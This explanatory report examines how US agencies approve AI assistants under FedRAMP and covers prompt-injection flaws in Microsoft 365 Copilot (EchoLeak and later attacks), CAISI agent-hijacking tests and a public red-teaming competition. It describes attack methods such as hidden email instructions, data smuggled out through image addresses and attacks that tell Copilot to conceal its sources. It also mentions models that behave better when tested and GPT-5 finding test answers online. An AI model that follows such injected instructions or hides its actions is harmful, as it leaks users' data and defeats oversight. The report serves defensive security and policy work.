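| Routine recurring | Regular operations and repairs | None | Ordinary patches, firewall updates, new access keys |
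| Adaptive | Less regular changes without substantive new risks that need in-depth assessment | Within 10 business days after the change | A difficult software upgrade, a new model in an approved AI service |
| Transformative | Changes with substantive risks likely to affect earlier risk decisions | 30 and 10 business days before the change, then within 5 business days of finishing it and of verifying it | A new hosting company, training on federal customer data |

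The provider decides which category a change belongs to. In its May 2025 draft guidance, FedRAMP made the provider "solely responsible" for this decision and expected the vast majority of significant changes to be adaptive. A provider that judged a change adaptive didn't have to consult its assessor. Under the 2026 rules, providers must keep records of how they evaluated each change, and FedRAMP can ask for them. In exceptional cases, FedRAMP can also require a provider to get advance approval for changes as a condition of a corrective action plan.

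Even for a transformative change, the rules only recommend an outside review, and only where the decision needs human judgement. In an emergency, a provider can make any change and complete the notices and assessment afterwards.

### Where GPT-5.5 fits

On 27 April, OpenAI announced that agencies could now use its most powerful models in its FedRAMP environment, "including GPT‑5.5", a new model. It is unclear from the announcement whether the assessors had examined the service with GPT-5.5 or OpenAI had added the model later.

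If OpenAI added the model later, the change was probably adaptive. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, the pilot rules in force that month, gives "Adding models to existing approved AI services" as an example of an adaptive change, as long as this doesn't expose federal customer data to new services. A model that runs on OpenAI's existing servers, behind the same login, fits this example well. FedRAMP added the example within a year of the May 2025 draft and kept the wording in the 2026 rules.

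An adaptive change requires the provider to verify "existing functionality and secure configuration after implementation". For a new model, OpenAI would confirm that users can still log in, the logs still work and each agency's files remain separate from other agencies' files. FedRAMP doesn't require a test of the model's behaviour before or after agencies get it. The indicator on automated testing of changes also applies, but the provider decides what to test.

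Some new models arguably belong in the transformative category. One of FedRAMP's criteria for it is whether a change "Alters the service risk profile", and a model that follows many more hidden instructions than its predecessor would do that. But the provider would have to test the model to find this out, and the rules don't require it to. In practice, they require an in-depth assessment only of changes that the provider already believes to be risky.

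Suppose the benefits agency's old model followed the instructions in one hostile email in 500 and the new one follows them in one in 50. Both models summarise mail correctly, so an ordinary functionality test would not detect the difference. If attackers send ten hostile emails each business day, the agency receives a hundred in the ten business days before the notice is due. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% with the old model and 87% with the new one. OpenAI's notice would have to summarise "any new risks identified", but it would omit this one because nobody would have identified it.

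A new model could equally be less vulnerable than the one it replaces, because vendors train new models to resist known attacks. A long wait for approval might then leave the agency with the more vulnerable model, so a mandatory delay would do little good without a comparison of the two.

### An approval that covers future models

Under FedRAMP's pilot rules, authorizing officials were expected "to account for the risk of cloud service providers making changes". An official who signs an authorization to operate (ATO) for ChatGPT in May also accepts models that OpenAI hasn't yet released. Nextgov/FCW reported that GPT-5.6, for example, reached federal customers under the existing certification in July, one day after its public release.

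An agency can test the current model itself, but the results may not stay useful for long. According to OpenAI's customer help page, *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the API includes the latest model family but no legacy models. OpenAI also provides snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model, so a developer can keep using the same version for a while. Once OpenAI withdraws that model family from the federal service, the agency has to move to a model it hasn't tested.

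OpenAI controls the software around the model more tightly than the model itself. According to the same page, agencies that use OpenAI's command-line coding tool must install exactly version 0.143.0-alpha.38, with an unmodified configuration file. This precision makes sense because a small difference in the program could send data to the wrong server. A change of model can also affect what happens to agency data, but it counts as an ordinary upgrade under FedRAMP's rules.

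### OpenAI's own adversarial tests

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model. The card reports the company's safety tests, which have included jailbreak and prompt injection attacks. An authorizing official can read it without requesting access.

FedRAMP's change rules don't require providers to report these results. The rules list ten items that every notification must contain, from the service's ID number to the name of the person who approved the change. One item is a copy of the business or security impact analysis, which could naturally include an attack success rate but doesn't have to. Providers may add any other information they consider relevant, so OpenAI can attach its test results.

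Even with the card attached, an official would have to judge how well it applies to the federal product. OpenAI chooses the attacks and the set-up for its tests, and the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT has different features from the commercial one. On the web, it currently supports only the basic chat mode. Its search tool uses OpenAI's stored copies of web pages rather than live pages.

Using stored pages prevents attackers from stealing text by including it in a web address, but OpenAI may have stored a hostile page, and hidden instructions in it can still reach the model. The help page also advises users who need current information to review the source separately and upload or paste the relevant material, which may contain hidden instructions too. A test of the commercial product could therefore overstate some risks for an agency and miss others.

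OpenAI aims to keep the federal version as close as possible to the commercial one, and lists a "Work mode" as coming soon. Each added feature changes what a successful prompt injection could do, even if the model stays the same. FedRAMP's "transformative" category of changes includes new AI capabilities that affect federal customer data in a different way, so a feature that let the assistant act on agency files might qualify. If it did, agencies would get 30 business days' notice, which is enough time to test the feature or decide to leave it off.

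### What speed gains and costs

The argument for moving quickly is that staff without an approved tool may use public chatbots instead. A caseworker with forty letters to answer may paste a claim into a personal account, where the agency has no contract, no control over the login and no logs. In the FedRAMP version, OpenAI doesn't train its models on customer data, and the agency can manage accounts and retrieve records. These protections apply whichever model is in use. For an agency whose staff already use public chatbots, they probably prevent more leaks than a model that scored better on tests with hostile emails would.

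Rapid updates have a similar benefit, because staff have a reason to go back to the public assistant if the approved one is a year behind it.

However, the pressure for speed also affects the agencies' own decisions. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their assistants to agencies for $1, before either had its own certification. FedScoop's sources saw the discounts as an attempt to push agencies to speed up their internal approvals. In December, FedRAMP's director told the board that OMB expected rapid adoption across government, and FedRAMP wrote of "legitimizing the use of these heavily discounted, available services". During internal approval, an official could insist on adversarial tests that the certification doesn't require, but is less likely to do so under pressure to sign quickly.

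Speed and testing conflict less than this suggests, because OpenAI could compare the old and new models before release, in the configuration that agencies use. FedRAMP could require each notification to include both models' attack success rates as an eleventh item, without requiring advance permission again. However, a notice that arrives ten business days after the change would still be late for an agency that wanted to refuse the new model.

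## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a disputed cloud review and a prompt injection flaw

Microsoft added Microsoft 365 Copilot to office software that agencies already used. Copilot answers questions by searching a user's email, files and chats, so its security depends partly on the cloud services that hold them. Microsoft runs separate versions of those services for government customers. The Government Community Cloud (GCC) is cheaper than GCC High, which is for data whose exposure could cause severe or catastrophic harm. In 2025, Microsoft offered Copilot as an add-on in GCC and planned to release it in GCC High and the Defense Department's version late that year, pending government authorisation.

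FedRAMP authorised GCC High in December 2024, before Copilot was available there, so its review did not cover Copilot. But an agency that adds Copilot relies on that review for the underlying email and chat services. In March 2026, the news organisation ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had approved GCC High without getting the information it had asked for. The report drew on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

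### The missing diagrams

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an independent assessor had evaluated it. FedRAMP began its review that April. The reviewers asked for a data flow diagram for each service in GCC High, showing how data moves from server to server and where the system encrypts it. Microsoft said this was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service.

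Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy. The paper left out where data is encrypted and decrypted, so FedRAMP could not check that encryption protected the data throughout its journey. FedRAMP then gave Microsoft a template, but former reviewers said the diagrams were never as detailed as FedRAMP had asked, even for Exchange.

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, which FedRAMP had already authorised, and stole email from senior officials. After a call with the White House, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, believed he had its support to stand firm. In October he ended the GCC High review and told Microsoft that it would have to start again. His staff had spent 480 hours on the product and held 18 technical sessions with the company.

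Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and had found other ways to share what the diagrams would have shown. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, said the diagrams always lacked something because FedRAMP had no standard for them. This is only a partial explanation, since FedRAMP had supplied the template and, according to its reviewers, Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. Without the diagrams, FedRAMP couldn't tell whether GCC High sent data unencrypted.

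### Why FedRAMP approved it anyway

By the end of 2023, the Justice Department had been using GCC High for more than three years. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, supported him and criticised FedRAMP's work. Rogers had authorised GCC High herself, and replacing it would have been expensive and difficult. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the job was unrelated to her decisions on GCC High.

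FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a different team, which set aside the diagrams and examined other evidence from Microsoft. The team finished reviewing only Exchange Online and the chat service Teams, but found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

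FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024. The team's main reason, according to its summary, was that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using" the product. The team also thought a conditional authorization would be more useful because FedRAMP could continue to oversee Microsoft. In an attached report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and advised agencies to read the package carefully. Microsoft says that it never received the team's critical findings and that it has met the conditions.

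There was a reasonable case for this decision. A refusal could have disrupted work at several agencies without making their existing data any safer, and officials could at least learn about the gaps from the attached report. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High. It told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves.

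The approval is hard to justify even on that view, because the team had found that the gaps would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions". The Justice Department's rules, for example, barred foreign citizens from maintaining its systems, but Microsoft used engineers in China to do so, including for GCC High, and didn't mention them in the security plan it gave the department. Microsoft says it told officials about the arrangement before 2020, but according to a Justice employee, officials learned of it from the press. Microsoft has since ended the practice in government systems.

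FedRAMP let agencies use GCC High during the review, and the longer the review took, the more agencies a refusal would have affected. Cheap AI assistants could create the same problem faster if staff come to depend on them before anyone has examined how they behave under attack.

### Who pays the assessor

Microsoft hired two independent firms to assess GCC High, first Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they had great difficulty getting the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence if they were unwilling to raise them with their clients or put them in official reports.

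This private channel helped FedRAMP learn about problems it might otherwise have missed, but the need for it suggests that assessors don't feel free to criticise their clients openly. Companies choose and pay their own assessors, so a firm known for harsh findings may lose business to a more lenient competitor.

Cloud providers pay the firms that assess them, which isn't unusual, since public companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. GSA denies that this creates an "inherent conflict of interest", as long as the auditors behave professionally and honour their contracts. An assessor who finds a problem should state it formally so that the provider can fix it. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says its discussions with FedRAMP were ordinary collaboration.

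The review process depends on someone checking the assessors' work. FedRAMP checked Kratos's work and thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. It put Kratos on a corrective action plan, under which the firm could eventually have lost its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

FedRAMP now has fewer people for this kind of oversight. In 2025, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut FedRAMP's staff and budget. ProPublica reported that about two dozen employees remained in March 2026, with an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. They were approving products at a record pace. GSA says reforms have strengthened FedRAMP's oversight. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026), ProPublica reporter Renee Dudley cited the cuts and the assessors' fees as warnings for federal AI adoption.

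Vendors pay the assessors who review their products, and this conflict of interest may be worse for AI assistants than for ordinary cloud software. An assessor who proposes testing with hostile emails, which FedRAMP doesn't require, raises the client's costs and may find a problem that a competing assessor would not have looked for.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, weeks after FedRAMP authorised GCC High, researchers at Aim Security privately told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot. An outsider could make Copilot disclose an organisation's private data by sending one email to an employee. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

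Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explained how the attack worked. After the email arrived, the employee only had to ask Copilot a question on a topic that led it to retrieve the message, without opening the email or clicking on anything. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker.

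This resembles the example of the hidden instruction in the caseworker's mailbox, except that the attack didn't use a tool for sending messages. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so requiring the employee to approve each outgoing message would not have stopped the theft. An official who considers an assistant safe because it can only read and answer would have missed this risk.

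EchoLeak is a form of indirect prompt injection. Ravia proposed a narrower term, "LLM Scope Violation", for cases where text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. In EchoLeak, an email from a stranger could determine what Copilot did with an internal file.

The basic method was already well known. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that similar attacks had appeared in a dozen products. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes them possible: access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out (Willison, 2025). Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot collect information from a user's inbox and hide it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the victim to click the link. Microsoft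 fixed the flaw in July 2024.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and published an advisory on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that, according to the advisory, nobody had exploited the flaw and users didn't need to do anything. Microsoft also told the researchers that no customers were affected. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the attack could tell Copilot not to mention the email, so a victim might not have noticed. But Microsoft is better placed than its customers to know, since the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services.

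The absence of victims doesn't mean that customers were safe before May. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a list of questions and answers, says that organisations using Copilot's default settings were very likely at risk, and that an organisation could set Copilot to ignore external email. But Ravia, from the same team, had written earlier that, as far as the team knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. The difference matters to agencies because they are responsible for their own settings. Ignoring external email is a strong defence if it works, but it would make Copilot much less useful to a benefits agency, whose claimants write from outside.

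Ratings of the flaw's severity also varied. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, combining how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much harm it could do. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical). The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, gave it 7.5 (high). Officials can't use either score to estimate the attack success rate, meaning the share of hostile emails that would have worked.

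### Which standard checks could have found it

Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, used public information to match the stages of the attack to controls in SP 800-53. They did not reproduce the attack. Their matches, in the second column below, help show what an assessor could have found at each stage.

| Defence, and how the attack got past it | Related controls | What a standard assessment could find |
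|---|---|---|
| A filter screened for prompt injection, but the email read like instructions to a human recipient | SI-10 (input validation), SI-8 (spam protection), SI-4 (monitoring) | That the filter exists and stops known attacks; new wording would need a separate test |
| Copilot could read only what the employee could read, but it combined an outsider's email with internal files | AC-6 (least privilege) | No fault, because the permissions were correct |
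| Software removed outside links from answers but missed some formats, and the browser's list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that could relay requests | AC-4 (information flow), SC-7 (boundary protection) | Both gaps, if testers examined the web application closely |
| Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email told it not to | AU-3, AU-6 and AU-12 (logging) | Whether logs record which messages Copilot read |

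A conventional penetration test would have been most likely to find a problem at the third stage. Testers routinely look for services that can be made to fetch outside addresses, and they could have found and reported the relay without knowing anything about language models. But the relay alone might have seemed a minor problem. It became serious because Copilot could put private data into the address, and a tester would have had to send Copilot hostile text to discover that.

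FedRAMP's traditional phishing test would not have helped, because it targets the provider's staff. A red-team exercise could have found the whole attack if its testers had targeted Copilot and had enough time. Aim co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the company's researchers took about three months to work out how Copilot functioned.

A data flow diagram might also have helped. The relay belonged to Teams, so a detailed enough diagram of Teams would have shown a service that could send requests outside Microsoft's network. FedRAMP wanted diagrams of GCC High mainly to check encryption, but they can also show unexpected ways for data to leave.

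The Aim researchers worked out the product's behaviour by experimenting with it, so they did not need such documents from Microsoft. This is a practical advantage of adversarial testing over document review, which can stall for years if the provider doesn't supply the documents. An assessor, or an agency with a test account, could have tried the same approach.

Agencies can't rely on outside researchers for adversarial testing, because researchers choose their own targets and may never examine a government version. Aim sold protection against this kind of attack, so it had a commercial reason to look for the flaw and stress its importance. Microsoft's fix and critical rating confirm that the problem was real, but one successful attack doesn't show how common such weaknesses are. Reddy and Gujral recommend continuous adversarial testing, before and after each new feature or data source, and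 including every successful attack in the tests for later versions.

### More Copilot flaws in 2026

Researchers kept finding ways to steal data through Copilot after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. The security company Varonis found a flaw called Reprompt, which needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. According to *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026), Varonis first discovered it in Copilot Personal, the consumer version.

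In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar attack on the business version, in which one click could expose emails, meeting details, private files and login codes. The attack combined a prompt injection carried in a link with two older kinds of web flaw. Microsoft had fully fixed the problem by then and had recorded no exploitation, according to its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

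Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reported that the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, on the basis that it required no user action. The database gave SearchLeak and EchoLeak the same score, while Microsoft's scores for the two were almost three points apart. An official who ranks flaws by score could prioritize them differently depending on the source.

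A third Varonis discovery, CoSnitch, followed in August. Attackers could use malicious links to plant instructions in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. These instructions can affect later conversations, so deleting the original message may not end the attack. Microsoft fixed this flaw on its servers too.

The closest successors to EchoLeak are three zero-click attacks on Copilot that became public on 3 December 2026 and are described in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The former Aim team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, found them. Each attack again began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*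 (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real-world use of the attacks.

In one of these attacks, data escaped even though Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic. FedRAMP's rules now require assessors to test such blocks. An assessor would have to try to get data out through Copilot itself, because an ordinary program on the same network might use a different route.

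*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' judgement that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their discovery of three new attacks supports this view, but Copilot may still have become safer, since the new attacks could have taken more skill or worked less often than the old one. Only repeated tests with the same method would show a trend.

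It is not publicly clear whether any of these flaws affected government customers. In its SearchLeak advisory, Microsoft named the product only as "M365 Copilot", without distinguishing between the commercial and government versions. The government versions may well have had some of the flaws, because searching email and files is Copilot's main purpose in any version. But they may have lacked a feature that one of the attacks needed. Microsoft could settle this by listing the affected government clouds in each advisory, which would help officials decide whether to search their logs for signs of an attack.

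### The House of Representatives bans Copilot, then adopts it

FedRAMP's rules apply to executive agencies, so they don't govern Congress's use of software. The House of Representatives leaves these decisions to its administrative and cybersecurity offices. In June 2023, the House restricted staff to limited use of the paid version of ChatGPT, and in March 2024 it banned Copilot.

Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) reported that the House removed and blocked Copilot on all its Windows devices. The House's chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, said its Office of Cybersecurity considered Copilot a risk because of "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024). The ban covered the commercial version.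 According to The Decoder, the House intended to separately evaluate a government version that Microsoft was planning for that summer.

In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that House members and staff would get Microsoft 365 Copilot after all. The House cited "heightened legal and data protections", and its technical staff had been testing the product since June, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). Johnson also justified the decision by telling staff that the United States "can and must win the AI race", FedScoop reported. The House planned a one-year pilot with up to 6,000 licences divided among its offices, and continued talks with other AI companies.

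The new protections addressed the reason for the ban, which was that House data might end up in a cloud the House hadn't approved. They did less about prompt injection. The pilot version could connect to a user's email and stored files, the same access that EchoLeak exploited. EchoLeak had become public the month the House's tests began. Microsoft had fixed that flaw, but contractual protections for data don't make a model less likely to follow malicious instructions in other emails.

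The House could refuse a Microsoft product more easily than FedRAMP could. It banned Copilot the year after its release, when few offices could have depended on it, and later committed to it for only one year. By the time FedRAMP's reviewers reached their verdict on GCC High, the Justice Department had been using that product for more than four years.

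## NIST's hijacking tests and model evaluations

Security companies found the Copilot flaws on their own initiative. The federal government also has testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within NIST. They attack AI models in simulated workplaces and count how often the attacks succeed. The unit was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute when this work began and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its test reports carry the name CAISI.

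### Hijacking a simulated office assistant

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, describes an early set of tests for "agent hijacking", CAISI's term for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a harmful task. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, a free test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings (office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack) and gives the agent tools in each.

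In each test, the user asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as summarize the day's email, but the data the agent reads contains instructions for a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. It was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks. CAISI fixed several bugs in the environment and added three kinds of malicious task:

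- downloading and running a program from an untrusted web address, which could let an attacker run any code on the user's computer;
- sending large amounts of the user's data, such as all their cloud files, to a stranger;
- emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

The agent frequently followed instructions of all three kinds.

CAISI then worked with testers from its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), on new attacks designed for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, to avoid measuring attacks that worked only on the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know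 much about an agency's systems.

The upgraded model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor did. A vendor could truthfully have advertised that improvement, but an official who saw only the 11% figure would have underestimated the model's weakness by a factor of seven. FedRAMP's indicator on automated tests of changes could have the same problem. A provider that reran an old set of hostile emails against each new model would notice weaker resistance to those emails, but could miss an attack designed for the new model.

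### Repeated attempts

Many tests, including AgentDojo's, try each attack once. A real attacker can usually try again.

If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For example, an attacker whose emails each have a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred emails.

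CAISI measured how repeated attempts changed the success rate of attacks on five malicious tasks. The mildest task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per task to 80% with 25.

The formula predicts a much larger increase. At 57% per try, the chance that 25 independent tries all fail is less than one in a billion, so the attacker should succeed almost every time. The results most likely differ because the formula assumes the same chance on every try, while 57% is an average over very different tasks. Suppose four of the five attacks worked 71% of the time and the fifth never worked. The average for one try would be 57%. After 25 tries, the first four would almost certainly have worked and the fifth would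 still have failed, so the average would be 80%. CAISI's real success rates varied more than this, but repeated tries still raise the average less than the formula predicts whenever a model resists some attacks almost completely.

An official who reads that an assistant has a 1% attack success rate needs to know what the testers varied. If every hostile email has a 1% chance of working, an attacker can keep resending the same one. If one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do, resending a failed email won't help, but an attacker who keeps changing the wording may soon find the one that works. CAISI repeated the same attacks, so an attacker who rewrites them could exceed its 80% success rate.

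CAISI also recommends reporting each task separately, because an average treats a harmless email and a stolen file as equally bad. In its tests, attempts to run a malicious program succeeded often and were highly damaging. Attempts to steal the five files succeeded less often, but CAISI still considered them a serious risk because the theft would do so much harm. The benefits agency would learn more from the rate at which an assistant forwards claimants' files than from any average.

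### Evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI used hijacking tests to compare different developers' models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the evaluation's 19 benchmarks measured capabilities such as software engineering.

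Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading US models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away the user's login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

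These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing between DeepSeek and a US model. They are less useful for deciding whether to approve a US model, because a twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. An average for several US models also doesn't help an official choose between ChatGPT and Claude.

This emphasis reflects CAISI's instructions. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The evaluations' political purpose doesn't make their measurements wrong, but it means the models US agencies use appear in them mainly for comparison.

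Not all of CAISI's 2026 evaluations covered security. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and reported in May that it was about eight months behind the leading US models. The report also compared the model's cost with a US rival's, but it included no hijacking or jailbreak results. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined how well Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the testers gave the model initial access to a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

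A capability test of this kind measures what an attacker could do with the model, while a hijacking test measures what an attacker could do to its users. Both matter for national security, but the official approving an assistant at a benefits agency mostly needs the hijacking test.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026, contains the most detailed security results of the year. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. CAISI tested it with HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents.

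For the first part of the test, CAISI collected 31 attacks from public sources. It combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions: an email, a calendar event and a document. For each model and combination, it tried the attacks in practice scenarios, then used the most effective one in new scenarios. This imitates an attacker who experiments before choosing a target. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

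CAISI then used an automated system to search repeatedly for attacks tailored to each model, using one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. Over five runs, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the US models whose weights are not public. As with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testing with the public attacks alone made the model look more resistant than it was.

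The results for malicious requests also depended on the form of the test. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on software.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, an AI security company, invited the public to attack AI agents in a three-week competition, because a small team can think of only so many attacks. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and was sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. Three of its authors work at CAISI. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI contributed to the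 method of analysis and receives competition data to improve its own tests.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the answer to the user. In one example, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. The user would then receive an ordinary-looking summary and miss the deadline.

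Participants found successful attacks on every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, but against Opus 4.5 in only 13. The correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test was weak and not statistically significant, so agencies can't assume that a more capable model is harder to hijack.

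The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. The attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One attack template used the claim that the model was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small wording changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

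A rate of 0.5% can therefore give a false sense of safety, because it includes every failed attempt by people who were still experimenting. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time, so someone who finds or buys such an attack has a much better chance of success than 0.5%.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because the participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. An ordinary outsider would probably do worse. But the rates average good and bad attacks together, so a skilled attacker who used only the best ones could do better. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, partly because participants spread their efforts unevenly.

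### What testers have standardised

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues reviewed industry cases and research and found that exercises called red teaming differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what decisions followed. They argued that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk came close to security theatre.

Testers have since agreed on more of the method for agent hijacking. AgentDojo, HijackEval and the competition all give an agent an ordinary task, put hostile instructions in the data it reads and check whether the agent follows them. Anyone can reuse *AgentDojo-Inspect*, NIST's code for CAISI's improved version of AgentDojo. Gray Swan has also published its test software, so agencies and independent assessors no longer have to invent such a test themselves.

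The attack success rate is still not a standard measure, however, because testers choose which attempts to count.

| Test | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's test of January 2025 | The strongest new attack, on office tasks set aside for measurement | 81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| CAISI's GLM-5.2 test, first part | The public attack that worked best in practice scenarios | 0% for GLM-5.2 |
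| Gray Swan's competition | Every attempt, whether skilled or not | 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models |

These figures don't show that GLM-5.2 is safer than Claude Opus 4.5, or that Opus 4.5 is 160 times safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A vendor's attack success rate is useful only if the vendor also explains how it chose the attacks, how many tries it allowed and what the agent had to do for an attack to count.

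NIST has asked outside experts how to measure and improve the security of agents. In its reply, Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, recommended research on models that recognise when they are being tested. Such a model might behave better in a test than in actual use. Scores on capability tests can also mislead. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking exercise by finding the answer online.

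### From a test result to an agency's decision

Even a well-designed test measures only one model at one time. In the competition's reruns, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. An agency relying on the older result would have overestimated the newer model's risk, and it would be more dangerous to underestimate the risk of a newer model that was more vulnerable. Four months after the competition paper came out, CAISI was comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, neither of which had been tested in the competition. Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition every quarter, which is closer to the pace at which vendors replace their models than FedRAMP's yearly assessment.

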